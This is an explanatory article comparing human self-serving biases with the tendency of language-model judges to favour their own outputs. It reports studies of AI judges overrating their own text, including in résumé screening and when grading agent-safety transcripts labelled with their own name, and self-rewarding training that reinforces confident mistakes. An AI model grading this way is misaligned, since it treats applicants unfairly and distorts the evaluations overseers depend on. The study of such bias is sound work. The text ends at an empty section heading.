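# Human self-serving bias and AI self-preference: how far the comparison holds

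## What AI self-preference is and what the comparison with people claims

AI self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate its own output, or things tied to itself, higher than their quality warrants. Researchers began writing about it in 2023, when they had started using models to grade other models' answers. They named it after the human tendency to think well of oneself and what one makes. It is still disputed whether the two tendencies share anything beyond the name. The answer matters in practice because models now screen job applications and supply part of the training signal for other models.

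### How a model grades text

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each "token" (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Developers train it on a very large amount of mostly human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its probabilities fit what the writers put next. To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers also train it further to give answers that people find helpful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way.

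The same program can serve as a judge. Someone gives it a question and two answers and asks which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this method and two variants, one in which the judge scores a single answer and one in which it is also given a correct solution. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts 85% of the time on the paper's 80 test questions, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Human grading is slow and expensive, which helps explain why the method caught on.

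The judge's reply is itself a token with a probability, so an experimenter can record how strongly a judge leans as well as which way. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, did this with news summaries. They asked each question twice, with the two summaries in swapped order, and averaged. The precaution matters a good deal: GPT-4 reversed its choice after the swap in 25% of cases, and Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, in 89%. (A judge that flips nine times in ten is mostly reporting which text came first.)

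A biased AI judge can distort training as well as evaluation, because developers also train models on its scores. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a scheme in which a model writes answers and scores them itself, the trainers adjust it toward the answers it scored higher, and the adjusted model begins the next round. The model improved at both answering and judging, which the paper calls "a kind of virtuous circle". In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) used a model's own verdicts as the only reward on number puzzles and integrals, without reference answers. With added practice problems that the model also wrote, they improved a small model by 8%. This can work because checking an integral is easier than finding one. But *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that a model in this kind of training tends to over-reward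 the mistakes it is confident about, and so grows more confident in them. If a judge overrates its own phrasing, training would presumably produce more of that phrasing every round.

### Four terms

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Take the probability *p* that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens as it came, and compute

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p* ).

If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. If it gives every token a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2. "She put the kettle on" has low perplexity, and "she put the kettle in escrow" has higher perplexity. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it picked tokens it had rated as probable.

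This kind of familiarity can even serve as the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a training scheme in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Of two answers of equal length, the one with lower perplexity always receives the higher reward. The same wording would receive the same reward whoever wrote it, because the calculation does not include authorship.

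A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's system prompt is widely believed to open with "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". An experimenter with direct access to a model can leave that line out or put in a false one, which nobody can do to a person.

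Cohen's *d* measures effect size by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results around them. If two classes average 75 and 67 on a test and pupils' scores typically differ from their class average by 10 points, *d* is 0.8, which by convention counts as large. Studies of models report far larger values, which need careful interpretation. When Lehr and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 assign good and bad words to its own name or a rival's, it favoured itself on 97% of items against GPT (*d* = 5.2) and 93% against Gemini (*d* = 2.0). The preference was nearly the same in both tests, but *d* was larger in the GPT test because Claude's answers varied less from one query to the next.

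The difficulty in defining self-preference lies in the words "than their quality warrants". A model that writes better answers than its rivals and then picks them has made no mistake, so identifying self-preference requires an outside standard of quality. Panickssery and colleagues use human readers as that standard, and count it as self-preference when a model scores its own text higher but people see no difference in quality. Their readers preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of pairs, but GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was much stronger. They say that by "self" they mean only that the writer and judge are the same underlying model, which does not show whether the model has any notion of itself.

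Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ask for more. They count as self-preference only the extra probability that a judge votes for its own inferior answer, over and above its vote for an equally inferior answer by another model. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answers 45% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 40%. Only the five points between them would count. (How much of the published evidence survives this correction is a matter for the discussion of statistical artifacts.)

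### Where the comparison began

Zheng and colleagues took the term "self-enhancement bias" from a 1986 paper by the psychologist Jonathon Brown on how people judge themselves and others. They used it for the possibility that a model acting as a judge favours its own answers. To check for this, they compared models' win rates (the share of head-to-head contests each model wins) under machine judges and under 58 human graders, mostly graduate students.

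GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the human graders gave it, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some of the other models. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists, because they had little data and the differences were small. They added that a cleaner test would be hard to run because one cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

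So the field first used the psychologists' term tentatively, but the term has since become established. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the method, defines self-enhancement bias without hedging as a tendency of judges and traces the concept to Brown. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that read images as well as text, lists it among the established biases and finds that recent models still tend to score their own outputs higher. Other authors write of "narcissism" or "self-love". Roytburg and colleagues remark on the "anthropomorphic tropes" in this literature, though their own title also refers to narcissists.

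### Résumés

The clearest example of how the bias could harm people comes from hiring, where applicants use models to write résumés and employers use models to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 real résumés written before chatbots became widespread and removed the opening summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 each wrote a replacement based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one for the same candidate, in random order and with no names attached, and picked the one it judged stronger.

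Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries. The gap between how often GPT-4o picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one was 97.6%, or 82% after a statistical adjustment for writing quality. Across the larger models, the adjusted gaps ran from 67% to 82%. Every pair has one winner, so if a model picks its own summary with probability *p*, the gap is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. An adjusted gap of 82% therefore means that GPT-4o would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one about 9 times.

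Xu and colleagues then simulated a shortlist. Five candidates each entered twice, once with a human-written summary and once with one written by the judge, and the judge chose four of the ten entries for interview. Across 24 occupations, the versions with the judge's own summary were shortlisted more often, by 23% to 60% (again a gap between the two groups), with the widest margins in sales and accounting. An applicant who happened to use the employer's model would have had an advantage over an equally qualified one who wrote unaided.

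Some of this preference may reflect real differences in quality. The adjustment for quality relies on computable features such as length, tone, word types and overlap with the rest of the résumé, and a summary can be better in ways that none of these capture. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, while the models were told to stay within the middle half of that range, so some of the human summaries must have been easy to beat. Xu and colleagues also had people compare summaries for three of the models, and those models still chose their own even where people preferred the human one. This is better evidence of self-preference, but the test was small, with three annotators per comparison and 30 pairs each. The effect also persisted when the models only polished the existing summaries, though GPT-4o's adjusted gap shrank to 49%.

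The more serious doubt comes from comparisons between models, where self-preference was inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, still favored its own summaries, with an adjusted gap of 12% over GPT-4o and 15.5% over Meta's LLaMA 3.3. But GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and LLaMA showed next to no preference. Measured against the human annotators, none of these gaps was statistically significant. A judge that merely preferred machine-polished prose, whichever model wrote it, would produce much the same results, strongly favoring its own summaries over those by human writers but showing no consistent preference for them over other models' summaries.

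### Three claims in one comparison

People who compare model judges to self-serving humans may be making any of three claims, and they often use evidence for one claim to support another.

The mildest claim is that the two behaviours look alike. People rate themselves above average and overvalue what they have made, and models often score their own text above its worth. Accepting this claim doesn't require believing anything about what goes on inside a model. Panickssery and colleagues take roughly this position, using "self" in a prosaic sense.

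A stronger claim is that the mechanism is alike, with similar steps leading from the input to the skewed judgement in people and models. Lehr and colleagues argue for something like this, holding that the preferences they measured rest on an association between "me" and "good", which they also see at the core of human self-regard. They grant that models have no sentience, no childhood and no evolutionary history that would have favoured self-love.

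The strongest claim is that people and AI models favour themselves from similar motives. A motive here is a goal of reaching a particular conclusion, which affects how one seeks and weighs evidence. The main alternative explanation is a statistical artifact, a pattern that looks like self-favouring but arises from how quality, error or familiarity is distributed or measured.

Three people are judging a school science fair. One is a father whose daughter has entered. He wants her to win, so he reads her poster twice and looks for flaws in everyone else's. The second, a physics teacher, has no favourite, but her own pupils' posters seem clearer to her because they use the notation she taught them. The third can't follow the projects and more or less guesses, and sometimes he picks his nephew. All three may vote for a child they have a connection to, but only the father would do so because he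 wants that child to win.

If the names are hidden, the father's bias disappears (unless he knows his daughter's handwriting), the teacher's doesn't change, and the guesser keeps guessing. The cause of a bias therefore helps predict when it will appear. A judge motivated to favour itself needs some clue to who wrote what, and its bias should follow that clue even when the clue is false. Bias from familiarity depends on the wording, so it should also favour a stranger who writes like the judge, and paraphrasing should weaken it. Bias from error should appear mostly on questions the judge cannot answer, and should help other models' wrong answers about as much as the judge's own.

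The models in the résumé experiment saw no names. A motive to favor their own work could have affected their choices only if they recognized their own prose by its style, and Xu and colleagues suspect that they did. When the researchers told the models not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written a summary, and to judge only the quality of the content, LLaMA's adjusted gap fell from 79% to 30%, but DeepSeek's fell only from 72% to 60%. That instruction may also have led the models to give less weight to style in general, so the drop is nearly as consistent with a preference for familiar style as with a motive to favor their own work.

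Anthropic reported a test of whether labels alone affect scores in the April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview. Claude models scored how safely an AI agent had behaved in a set of transcripts, all produced by a different, weaker model. Only the label changed, naming either Claude or another company's model as the author, so any difference in score must come from the label. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the label named Claude, while for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The label alone can therefore affect how some models score, but this doesn't establish that they have a motive.

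Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people's self-serving judgements require a motive, or whether some result from ordinary reasoning from lopsided information. If a given human bias does result from such reasoning, people and models could share a mechanism for it without either having a motive.

There are four competing views of AI self-preference. On the artifact view, most of what experiments have recorded as self-preference comes from judges' errors and familiar wording, and has little to do with whose text it is. On the self-image view, a model that has been told who it is attaches favourable associations to that identity, and these shape its judgements. On the commitment view, having just produced or chosen something skews a model's judgement of it, much as people stand by their decisions. On the inheritance view, models learn the bias from training text in which people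 constantly take credit and make excuses.

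## Four ways people favour themselves

Psychologists have run experiments on how people favour themselves for about half a century, much longer than researchers have studied self-preference in AI. They have found several distinct effects rather than one general habit of self-flattery. Each effect has its own standard experiment and weakens or even reverses under different conditions. Psychologists still argue about what causes these effects, but they agree more about how large they are and when they occur.

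### Taking credit and passing blame

Self-serving attribution means crediting success to oneself and blaming failure on circumstances or other people. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, illustrate it with drivers, who are likely to mention the weather or the other driver after an accident, but their own quick reactions after narrowly avoiding one. Psychologists sort attributions, or explanations of why something happened, into internal causes, such as ability and effort, and external ones, such as luck or other people's actions.

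Either driver may be right, so anecdotes prove little. The standard experiment avoids this problem by inventing the results. People take a test on which they can't easily judge their own performance. The experimenter then tells some of them, chosen at random, that they did well and the rest that they did badly, and asks everyone to explain the result. Because chance decided who "succeeded", the two groups are equally able on average, so if the "successful" group cites ability more often, a real difference in ability can't be the reason. Researchers also ask people to explain real events from their lives, or imagined ones, as in the widely used Attributional Style Questionnaire, which *Performance Feedback Processing Is Positively Biased As Predicted by Attribution Theory* describes. These methods are convenient but lack random assignment.

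Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, ran a variant with 20 pairs of Stanford students. Each student matched 18 photographs of strangers with the strangers' descriptions of themselves, which the experimenter presented as a test of "social intelligence". One student in each pair then received a score of 14 and a rank at the 80th percentile, and the other a score of 6 and a rank at the 30th. Asked whether the test was any good, the student with the high score gave the more favourable answer in 15 of the 20 pairs. In those 15 pairs the average ratings of the test's validity were 4.5 and 2.1 on a seven-point scale. (Leaving out the five pairs that did not show the bias makes this gap wider than it would be for everyone.)

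The main estimate of the size of the effect comes from *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004), a meta-analysis that pooled 503 results from 266 studies. It counted explanations as more self-serving if they attributed good events to more internal, lasting and general causes than bad events. For example, "I'm clever" is a more internal, lasting and general explanation for a good mark than "I happened to revise the right chapter".

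The average *d* was 0.96, which is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, people take more credit in the average explanation of a good event than in about 83% of the explanations of bad ones. Nearly every sample showed the bias, but its size varied a great deal. The average *d* was 1.05 in American samples, 0.70 in other Western ones and 0.30 in Asian ones. Children and older adults showed the most bias. *The foreign language effect on the self-serving bias* reports an experiment in a high school classroom. The researchers doubted that they would find the bias there, because earlier meta-analyses had put continental Western Europeans and young teenagers among the groups that show it least.

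Depression made an even bigger difference than culture. Mezulis and colleagues found a *d* of 1.28 in people without any mental disorder, 0.46 in people with anxiety and 0.21 in people with depression, who still leaned slightly towards crediting themselves. *Depressive realism* (2012), a meta-analysis named after the idea that depressed people see themselves more accurately than others do, pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants. Depressed people were still positively biased (*d* = 0.14), though less so than other people (*d* = 0.29). Mezulis and colleagues also found less bias in depressed people, but the gap they found was far larger, so how much depression matters seems to depend heavily on what researchers measure.

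The strength of the bias depends on the situation as well as the person. Shepperd and colleagues review experiments in which people explained their test results in more self-serving ways when told the test was well established than when told it was new and unproven. People also claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when they thought the group would see them. People who expect to do badly show less of the bias, and sometimes reverse it, blaming themselves for failure more than they credit themselves for success. Some early studies reported that men were more self-serving than women, but those studies had used tasks, such as throwing darts, at which men expected to do well. On tasks where women expected to do better, women showed more of the bias.

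### Better than average

The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average of their group. In the 1970s the organisation behind the SAT, the American college entrance test, asked about a million test takers to compare themselves with their peers. Sixty per cent put themselves above average in athletic ability, 70% in leadership and 85% in getting along with others. In another survey, 94% of the teaching staff at the University of Nebraska rated themselves above-average teachers. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) cite both surveys as classic examples of the effect in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*.

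The arithmetic is a little less damning than it looks. Suppose nine drivers have had no accidents and a tenth has had ten. The average is one accident each, and nine of the ten drivers really are better than average. Only half of a group can be above the median, the person in the middle, but most of a group can be above the mean if a few members are very bad. So it matters exactly what the researcher asks, and Zell and colleagues distinguish four methods:

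| Method | What people do | Samples | Average effect (*d*z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Rate themselves against the average peer on one scale | 120 | 0.91 |
| Indirect | Rate themselves and the average peer on separate scales | 102 | 0.70 |
| Percentile | Say what percentage of their peers they equal or beat | 45 | 0.62 |
| Forced choice | Say whether they are above or below average | 7 | 1.00 |

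The measure in the last column is a relative of Cohen's *d* for studies in which one group of people supplies all the ratings. For the direct method it is

*d*z = (average answer − midpoint of the scale) / spread of the answers.

On a seven-point scale, the midpoint of 4 stands for "about the same as the average person". If people's answers average 4.9 with a standard deviation of 1.15, then *d*z is 0.9/1.15, or 0.78. The indirect method subtracts each person's rating of the average peer from their rating of themselves, then divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences.

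The 0.78 is also the overall result of the meta-analysis, which covers 291 samples and more than 950,000 people. On a bell curve, it would mean that about 78% of people place themselves above the midpoint. People also seem to believe their own ratings. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people bet money that they would outscore others on a test, and experiments in which paying people for accurate self-assessments did not remove the bias.

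The effect depends strongly on the quality being rated. It was larger for personality traits, such as kindness (0.89), than for abilities, such as mathematics (0.51). In studies that asked about both good and bad qualities, it was larger for the good ones (0.92) than for the bad ones (0.62).

The better-than-average effect reverses on hard tasks. In seven samples with separate ratings for easy and hard abilities, people rated themselves well above average on the easy ones (an effect of 1.10) and well below average on the hard ones (−0.52). Juggling and computer programming are typical hard abilities. Most people can't juggle, so someone who can't is about average, yet such people tend to rank themselves below their peers. On a bell curve, an effect of −0.52 would put about 70% of people below the midpoint, but it is as impossible for 70% of people to be below the median as it is for most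 people to be above it. Both sides of the dispute over causes have had to account for this reversal.

Culture also matters, but its influence seems to depend on the trait. In 11 studies that tested both groups, the effect was 0.98 for Westerners and 0.40 for East Asians. Three of these studies separated individualist traits, such as being independent or unique, from collectivist ones, such as being cooperative or loyal. The gap was wide on individualist traits (1.20 for Westerners and 0.41 for East Asians), but both groups rated themselves similarly above average on collectivist ones (0.96 and 1.03). Three studies are not many, but they suggest that East Asians favour themselves mainly on qualities their culture prizes.

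The better-than-average effect changes with age differently than self-serving attribution does. Zell and colleagues estimate that it declines steadily, from 1.01 at age five to 0.44 at age seventy, whereas Mezulis and colleagues found that older adults were among the most self-serving in explaining events. If a single trait of self-regard produced both effects, we would expect them to rise and fall together.

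Journals' preference for striking results may have inflated some of these numbers. Most of Zell and colleagues' checks suggested only slight inflation. Under the harshest assumption they tried, that journals had strongly favoured results in the expected direction, the overall effect fell to 0.50, the percentile effect to 0.21 and the effect for abilities to 0.09. They found little sign of bias that severe, but the drops show that the evidence is weakest for the percentile method, which best avoids the problem of the ten drivers, and for abilities, which a test can check.

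### Seeing bias in everyone else

The bias blind spot is a tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Pronin and colleagues first measured it by giving 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight well-documented biases, including self-serving attribution. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

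Students at a selective university might justifiably think they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, with students rating themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport again found people claiming to be less biased than those around them.

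People made this claim about only some failings. The students thought themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the habit of underestimating how long a job will take. Pronin and colleagues point out that people notice these failings in themselves, for example when they miss a deadline. In the airport survey they tested this idea with 16 biases, which six raters had sorted by how aware people are of having them. The travellers thought themselves less prone than others to the biases that are hard to notice, by about half a point on a nine-point scale, but no less prone to the noticeable ones. However, the biases that are hard to notice also tend to be the more embarrassing ones. Sorting the biases by embarrassment predicted the travellers' answers just as well, so the survey can't separate the two explanations.

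Telling people about a bias does not make them see it in themselves. In another study, 91 Stanford students rated themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read about the better-than-average effect, including that 70–80% of people show it, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% said they had rated themselves too highly, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of them were right, since about 45 of the 91 would be in the top half if the group was typical of Stanford, but 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

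The paired students who took the "social intelligence" test then rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. Among pairs that had shown the self-serving bias, students saw more influence on their partner (4.30 out of 7) than on themselves (3.57). Almost all of this gap came from high scorers, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67, apparently because they suspected that a low score had prompted their partner's criticism of the test. Low scorers saw about as much bias in their partner's praise of the test as in their own criticism of it.

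Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, proposed that people judge whether someone else is biased by looking at what that person did, but check themselves for bias by searching their own thoughts and feelings for a wish to be unfair. Most biases leave no such trace, so people find nothing and take this as evidence that they were objective.

*The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes the experiments behind this account. Test takers were all told that they had done badly on the social intelligence test. They thought aloud about whether the test was valid, rated its validity, and then rated how biased their own rating had been. Observers saw each test taker's score and validity rating, and half of them also heard the recording of the person's thoughts. Observers saw more bias in harsher ratings, with a correlation of 0.48 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where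 0 means no relation). Among the test takers themselves the correlation was 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance, so those who judged the test harshly did not reliably think themselves more biased than those who judged it favourably.

Only 3 of the 27 test takers voiced any suspicion of bias while thinking aloud, which fits the idea that people search their thoughts for bias and find none. Hearing these innocent-sounding thoughts did not change the observers' judgements, even though most observers accepted the recordings as genuine. So the two groups do not differ just because observers lack access to the other person's thoughts. Observers who heard those thoughts still judged by behaviour. A similar experiment on the better-than-average effect found the same pattern.

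Another experiment looked at people who do find signs of possible bias when they look inward. Students read about an invented plan by their university to take 20% off the admission scores of applicants from the northeastern United States, where many of the students came from. Those from the Northeast tended to feel annoyed, and took the annoyance as a sign that they might be biased. The questionnaire was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some of the students that other people had found the colour irritating. Northeasterners who heard this rated themselves as less biased than those who did not, because they could attribute their annoyance to the paper and no longer counted it as evidence of bias.

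The best evidence for the account comes from trying to weaken people's faith in introspection. Pronin and Kugler had some students read an article about how poorly people know the causes of their own behaviour. Then, in what looked like a separate study, the students rated how biased they were compared with their classmates. They showed no blind spot, while students who had read an unrelated article did. The article on self-ignorance might have made students answer more humbly whatever they thought about introspection. Still, it was more effective than a plain description of the better-than-average effect, which had mostly failed.

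### Valuing what one has made

People value a thing more because they made it, even when it is identical to a ready-made one. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named this effect after the furniture company whose customers assemble their own purchases. In the simplest experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled, then named the most they would pay for it. The experimenters would draw a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much would buy the box at that price. Since the bid affected only whether students bought the box, not what they paid, the sensible bid was whatever the box was worth to them.

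The builders bid 78 cents on average and the non-builders 48, which works out at a medium-sized effect (*d* of about 0.6). The builders also liked their boxes more. The boxes were plain and left no room for personal taste, so designing them to suit themselves can't explain why the builders valued them more.

To compare makers' valuations with other people's, Norton and colleagues asked people at a student centre to fold a paper frog or crane from written instructions. The folders bid 23 cents for their own work. Other people, who did not know who had made what, bid 5 cents for the same objects and 27 cents for frogs and cranes by experienced folders. The beginners therefore valued their own work nearly as highly as others valued the experienced folders' work. In a small follow-up, 14 students bid 19 cents for the cranes they had folded and guessed that the average student would bid 21, so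 they did not seem to realise that other people would value their cranes less than they did.

The effect weakened when people took their work apart. Norton and colleagues gave pairs of people small Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces, and each person bid on both their own set and their partner's:

| What people did with the set | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
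| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Builders bid twice as much for their own set as for their partner's. In the other two groups the difference was so small that it could have been chance. People who had taken their set apart had handled it the longest and could have rebuilt it in a few minutes, but they bid about half as much as those whose set was intact. Time spent with an object is evidently not enough to produce the effect.

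Leaving the work unfinished had a similar result. In the last experiment, 39 students started assembling the storage box, but the experimenters stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, and those who were stopped bid 59 cents. This is weaker evidence than the Lego result, because an unfinished box is slightly worse, so a buyer might reasonably pay less for it. The experiment also had no group with ready-made boxes, so it doesn't show whether the students who were stopped valued their boxes more than a non-builder would have.

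The bids are informative only when compared within an experiment, because people who had built a complete box bid 78 cents in one experiment and $1.46 in another. The samples were small, most of the participants were students, and the items were inexpensive. Norton and colleagues suspect that the effect extends to expensive things, such as a brick path laid by the homeowner, but did not test this.

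### What each effect needs

In all four cases, people judge themselves or their work more generously than they judge someone else in the same position, and they usually seem sincere. They stand by their ratings of themselves after reading about the bias, and they expect strangers to share their high opinion of an origami crane they folded badly.

The four effects arise under different conditions. Self-serving attribution requires an outcome, because people can't take credit or avoid blame until something has gone well or badly. The better-than-average effect and the bias blind spot require other people to compare oneself with. The IKEA effect requires only that people have finished making something and know that they made it.

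A language model that prefers its own summary most closely resembles a person bidding on a box they built. The methods are also similar, since Norton and colleagues used strangers' bids as their outside standard and Panickssery and colleagues used human readers. But everyone who folded a crane knew which one was theirs, whereas the models in the résumé experiment saw no names. Norton and colleagues did not ask people to bid without knowing which crane they had folded, so their results don't show whether people would still favour their own work.

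## How psychologists tested whether a motive causes these biases

From the mid-1970s psychologists argued over whether people favour themselves because they want to or because the information they have supports a favourable view. They sometimes called this the dispute between "hot" and "cold" cognition. It began with self-serving attribution and spread to the better-than-average effect, which economists also debated.

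### Whether expecting success is enough

In 1975 Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed the experiments on self-serving attribution and found little support for a general self-serving bias. The experiments provided some evidence that people take credit for success, but very little that they protect themselves by explaining failure away. Miller and Ross also thought people might take credit for success without wanting to look good.

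Their main reason was that people expect to succeed. As *Attributing the causes of group performance* recounts, the psychologist Daryl Bem had argued in 1972 that people attribute expected results to something about themselves and unexpected results to circumstances. Miller and Ross added that most people, and college students especially, have a long record of success. Suppose a student has passed 19 exams and fails the twentieth. Her ability was much the same on all 20 days, so it can't easily explain the failure, whereas a sleepless night or an odd set of questions can. A stranger who knew her record would reason the same way, even with no wish to protect her feelings.

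Miller and Ross also pointed out that someone whose scores rise as he practises can see his results change with his effort. If he practises and keeps failing, he sees no such change, so he has less reason to think that the result depends on him.

If expectations cause the bias, people who expect to fail should show the opposite bias. The experiments that Shepperd and colleagues review suggest that they sometimes do, which a wish to look good does not obviously predict. Expectations therefore probably explain part of the bias, but psychologists disagree about whether they explain all of it.

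Miron Zuckerman replied in a 1979 review that people made self-serving attributions for failure as well as success in most, though not all, kinds of experiment. He thought that a need to protect self-esteem explained them better. Other studies tested the two explanations against each other. Stephan and Gollwitzer (1981), in *Affect as a Mediator of Attributional Egotism*, report that the results mostly favoured the self-esteem explanation, and that people were more self-serving when they cared about the task. Miller himself published one of the studies they cite for this last point, a year after his review with Ross.

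### Why more experiments did not settle it

In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that experiments of this kind could not settle whether a motive causes these biases. Kunda (1990) explains in a review that theorists could give both a motivational and a cognitive account of any study.

If students make more excuses for a low score when the experimenter says that the test measures intelligence, the motivational explanation is that they have more to lose. But their expectations could also explain the excuses. Students tend to believe that they are intelligent, so a low score on an intelligence test surprises them more than a low score on an unfamiliar puzzle, and a surprising result calls for an unusual explanation. Motives can likewise explain results that seem to support the expectation account. If people who expect to fail blame themselves, supporters of the motivational account can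 say that they are avoiding a boast which the next test might expose.

Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed Tetlock and Levi's suggestion that psychologists should build precise models of how people arrive at an explanation, instead of testing motivational accounts against cognitive ones. In their two-stage model, a person first recalls relevant knowledge and then uses it to choose an explanation. Telling people that a test matters affects which knowledge they recall. An experimenter who makes a test seem more important to increase motivation may therefore also change the information people reason from.

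The psychologist Arie Kruglanski later noted that Tetlock and Levi had explained why neither side could ever win the debate, and that Kunda had nevertheless concluded that one side had won.

### How most drivers can rationally think they are better than average

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, showed that most drivers can rate themselves above the median without any of them making a mistake in reasoning. The better-than-average effect therefore doesn't by itself show that drivers are biased, even though half of them are below the median.

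In their example, drivers come in three equally common skill levels, with yearly accident chances of 47/80, 9/16 and 1/20. Drivers know these figures but do not know their own level. With 240 drivers, a typical year looks like this:

| Skill | Drivers | Chance of an accident | Have an accident | Have none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 47/80 | 47 | 33 |
| Medium | 80 | 9/16 | 45 | 35 |
| High | 80 | 1/20 | 4 | 76 |
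| All | 240 | | 96 | 144 |

At the start of the year, each driver has a one-in-three chance of being highly skilled. By the end, 144 of the 240, or 60%, have had no accident. Of those 144, 76 are highly skilled, so a driver who knows only that she has had no accident should put her chance of being in the top third at 76/144, or 53%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer:

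P(high | no accident) = (1/3 · 19/20) / (1/3 · 33/80 + 1/3 · 7/16 + 1/3 · 19/20) ≈ 0.53.

A driver who had no accident now has an expected chance of an accident of about 30%, against 40% for drivers in general. If a psychologist asks how she compares with other drivers, "better than average" is the sensible reply, and 60% of drivers will give it. The drivers who did have an accident should put their chance of being in the top third at only 4/96, or about 4%. Across all 240 drivers, the average believed chance of being in the top third is exactly one in three, as it should be. The drivers look overconfident because the survey records only whether they placed themselves above or below average, not how sure they were.

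*Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007), an earlier version of the argument, shows how much a single ranking leaves out. A woman has to guess how her reaction time compares with other people's. She thinks 0.3 seconds is the most likely value, but slower times are also quite possible. Her most likely time would put her in the eighth tenth of the population, counting up from the slowest, her median estimate in the seventh, and her mean estimate in the sixth. She could honestly give any of these answers based on the same beliefs.

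Benoît and Dubra argue only that this kind of survey can't reveal overconfidence, not that people are free of it. Psychologists had often assumed that such surveys could reveal it. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), for instance, cite the survey in which 94% of professors called their work above average and say this "cannot possibly be true".

The argument also yields a test for real errors, which Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, set out. Suppose a fraction *x* of people each believe that they have at least a probability *q* of being in the top fraction *y*, where *q* is larger than *y*. Rational people could hold these beliefs only if

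*q* · *x* ≤ *y*.

If 80 out of 100 people each had at least a 50% chance of being in the top 30, we would expect at least 40 of them to be there, but only 30 can be.

The professors narrowly pass this test. If 94% of them each thought they had a 53% chance of being in the top half, *q* · *x* would be 0.498, below the limit of 0.5. But for the beliefs to average out correctly, the other 6% would have to be about 97% sure that they were in the bottom half. This is mathematically possible but seems very unlikely at a real university.

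A well-known survey of drivers by Ola Svenson fails the test outright. In his American group, 82.5% placed themselves in the safest or most skilled 30%, and with *q* at one half the most that rational people could manage is 60%. (This assumes that people who put themselves in the top 30% think they have at least an even chance of being there, which is plausible, but Svenson did not ask.)

Benoît and colleagues tried to remove that doubt by offering people money. They analysed the choices of 129 people who had seen a sample of an easy quiz and were about to take it. One choice was between winning $10 if their score reached the top 30% of previous takers and winning $10 if they drew a blue chip from a bag in which half the chips were blue. Someone who cares only about the money should choose the quiz only if she thinks she has at least an even chance of reaching the top 30%. In this experiment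 and a second one, the researchers found that people placed themselves too high, although not every test showed it.

The advertisement for the first experiment promised that earnings would depend on performance, which tends to attract confident people, and some people may also enjoy betting on themselves. Of the other studies that tested this properly, two found the error and two did not. So some of the better-than-average effect seems to survive the correction, at least on easy tasks, but much less than appears in the surveys. What survives might still have nothing to do with a motive, because people can make errors without wanting to.

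### Regression to the mean

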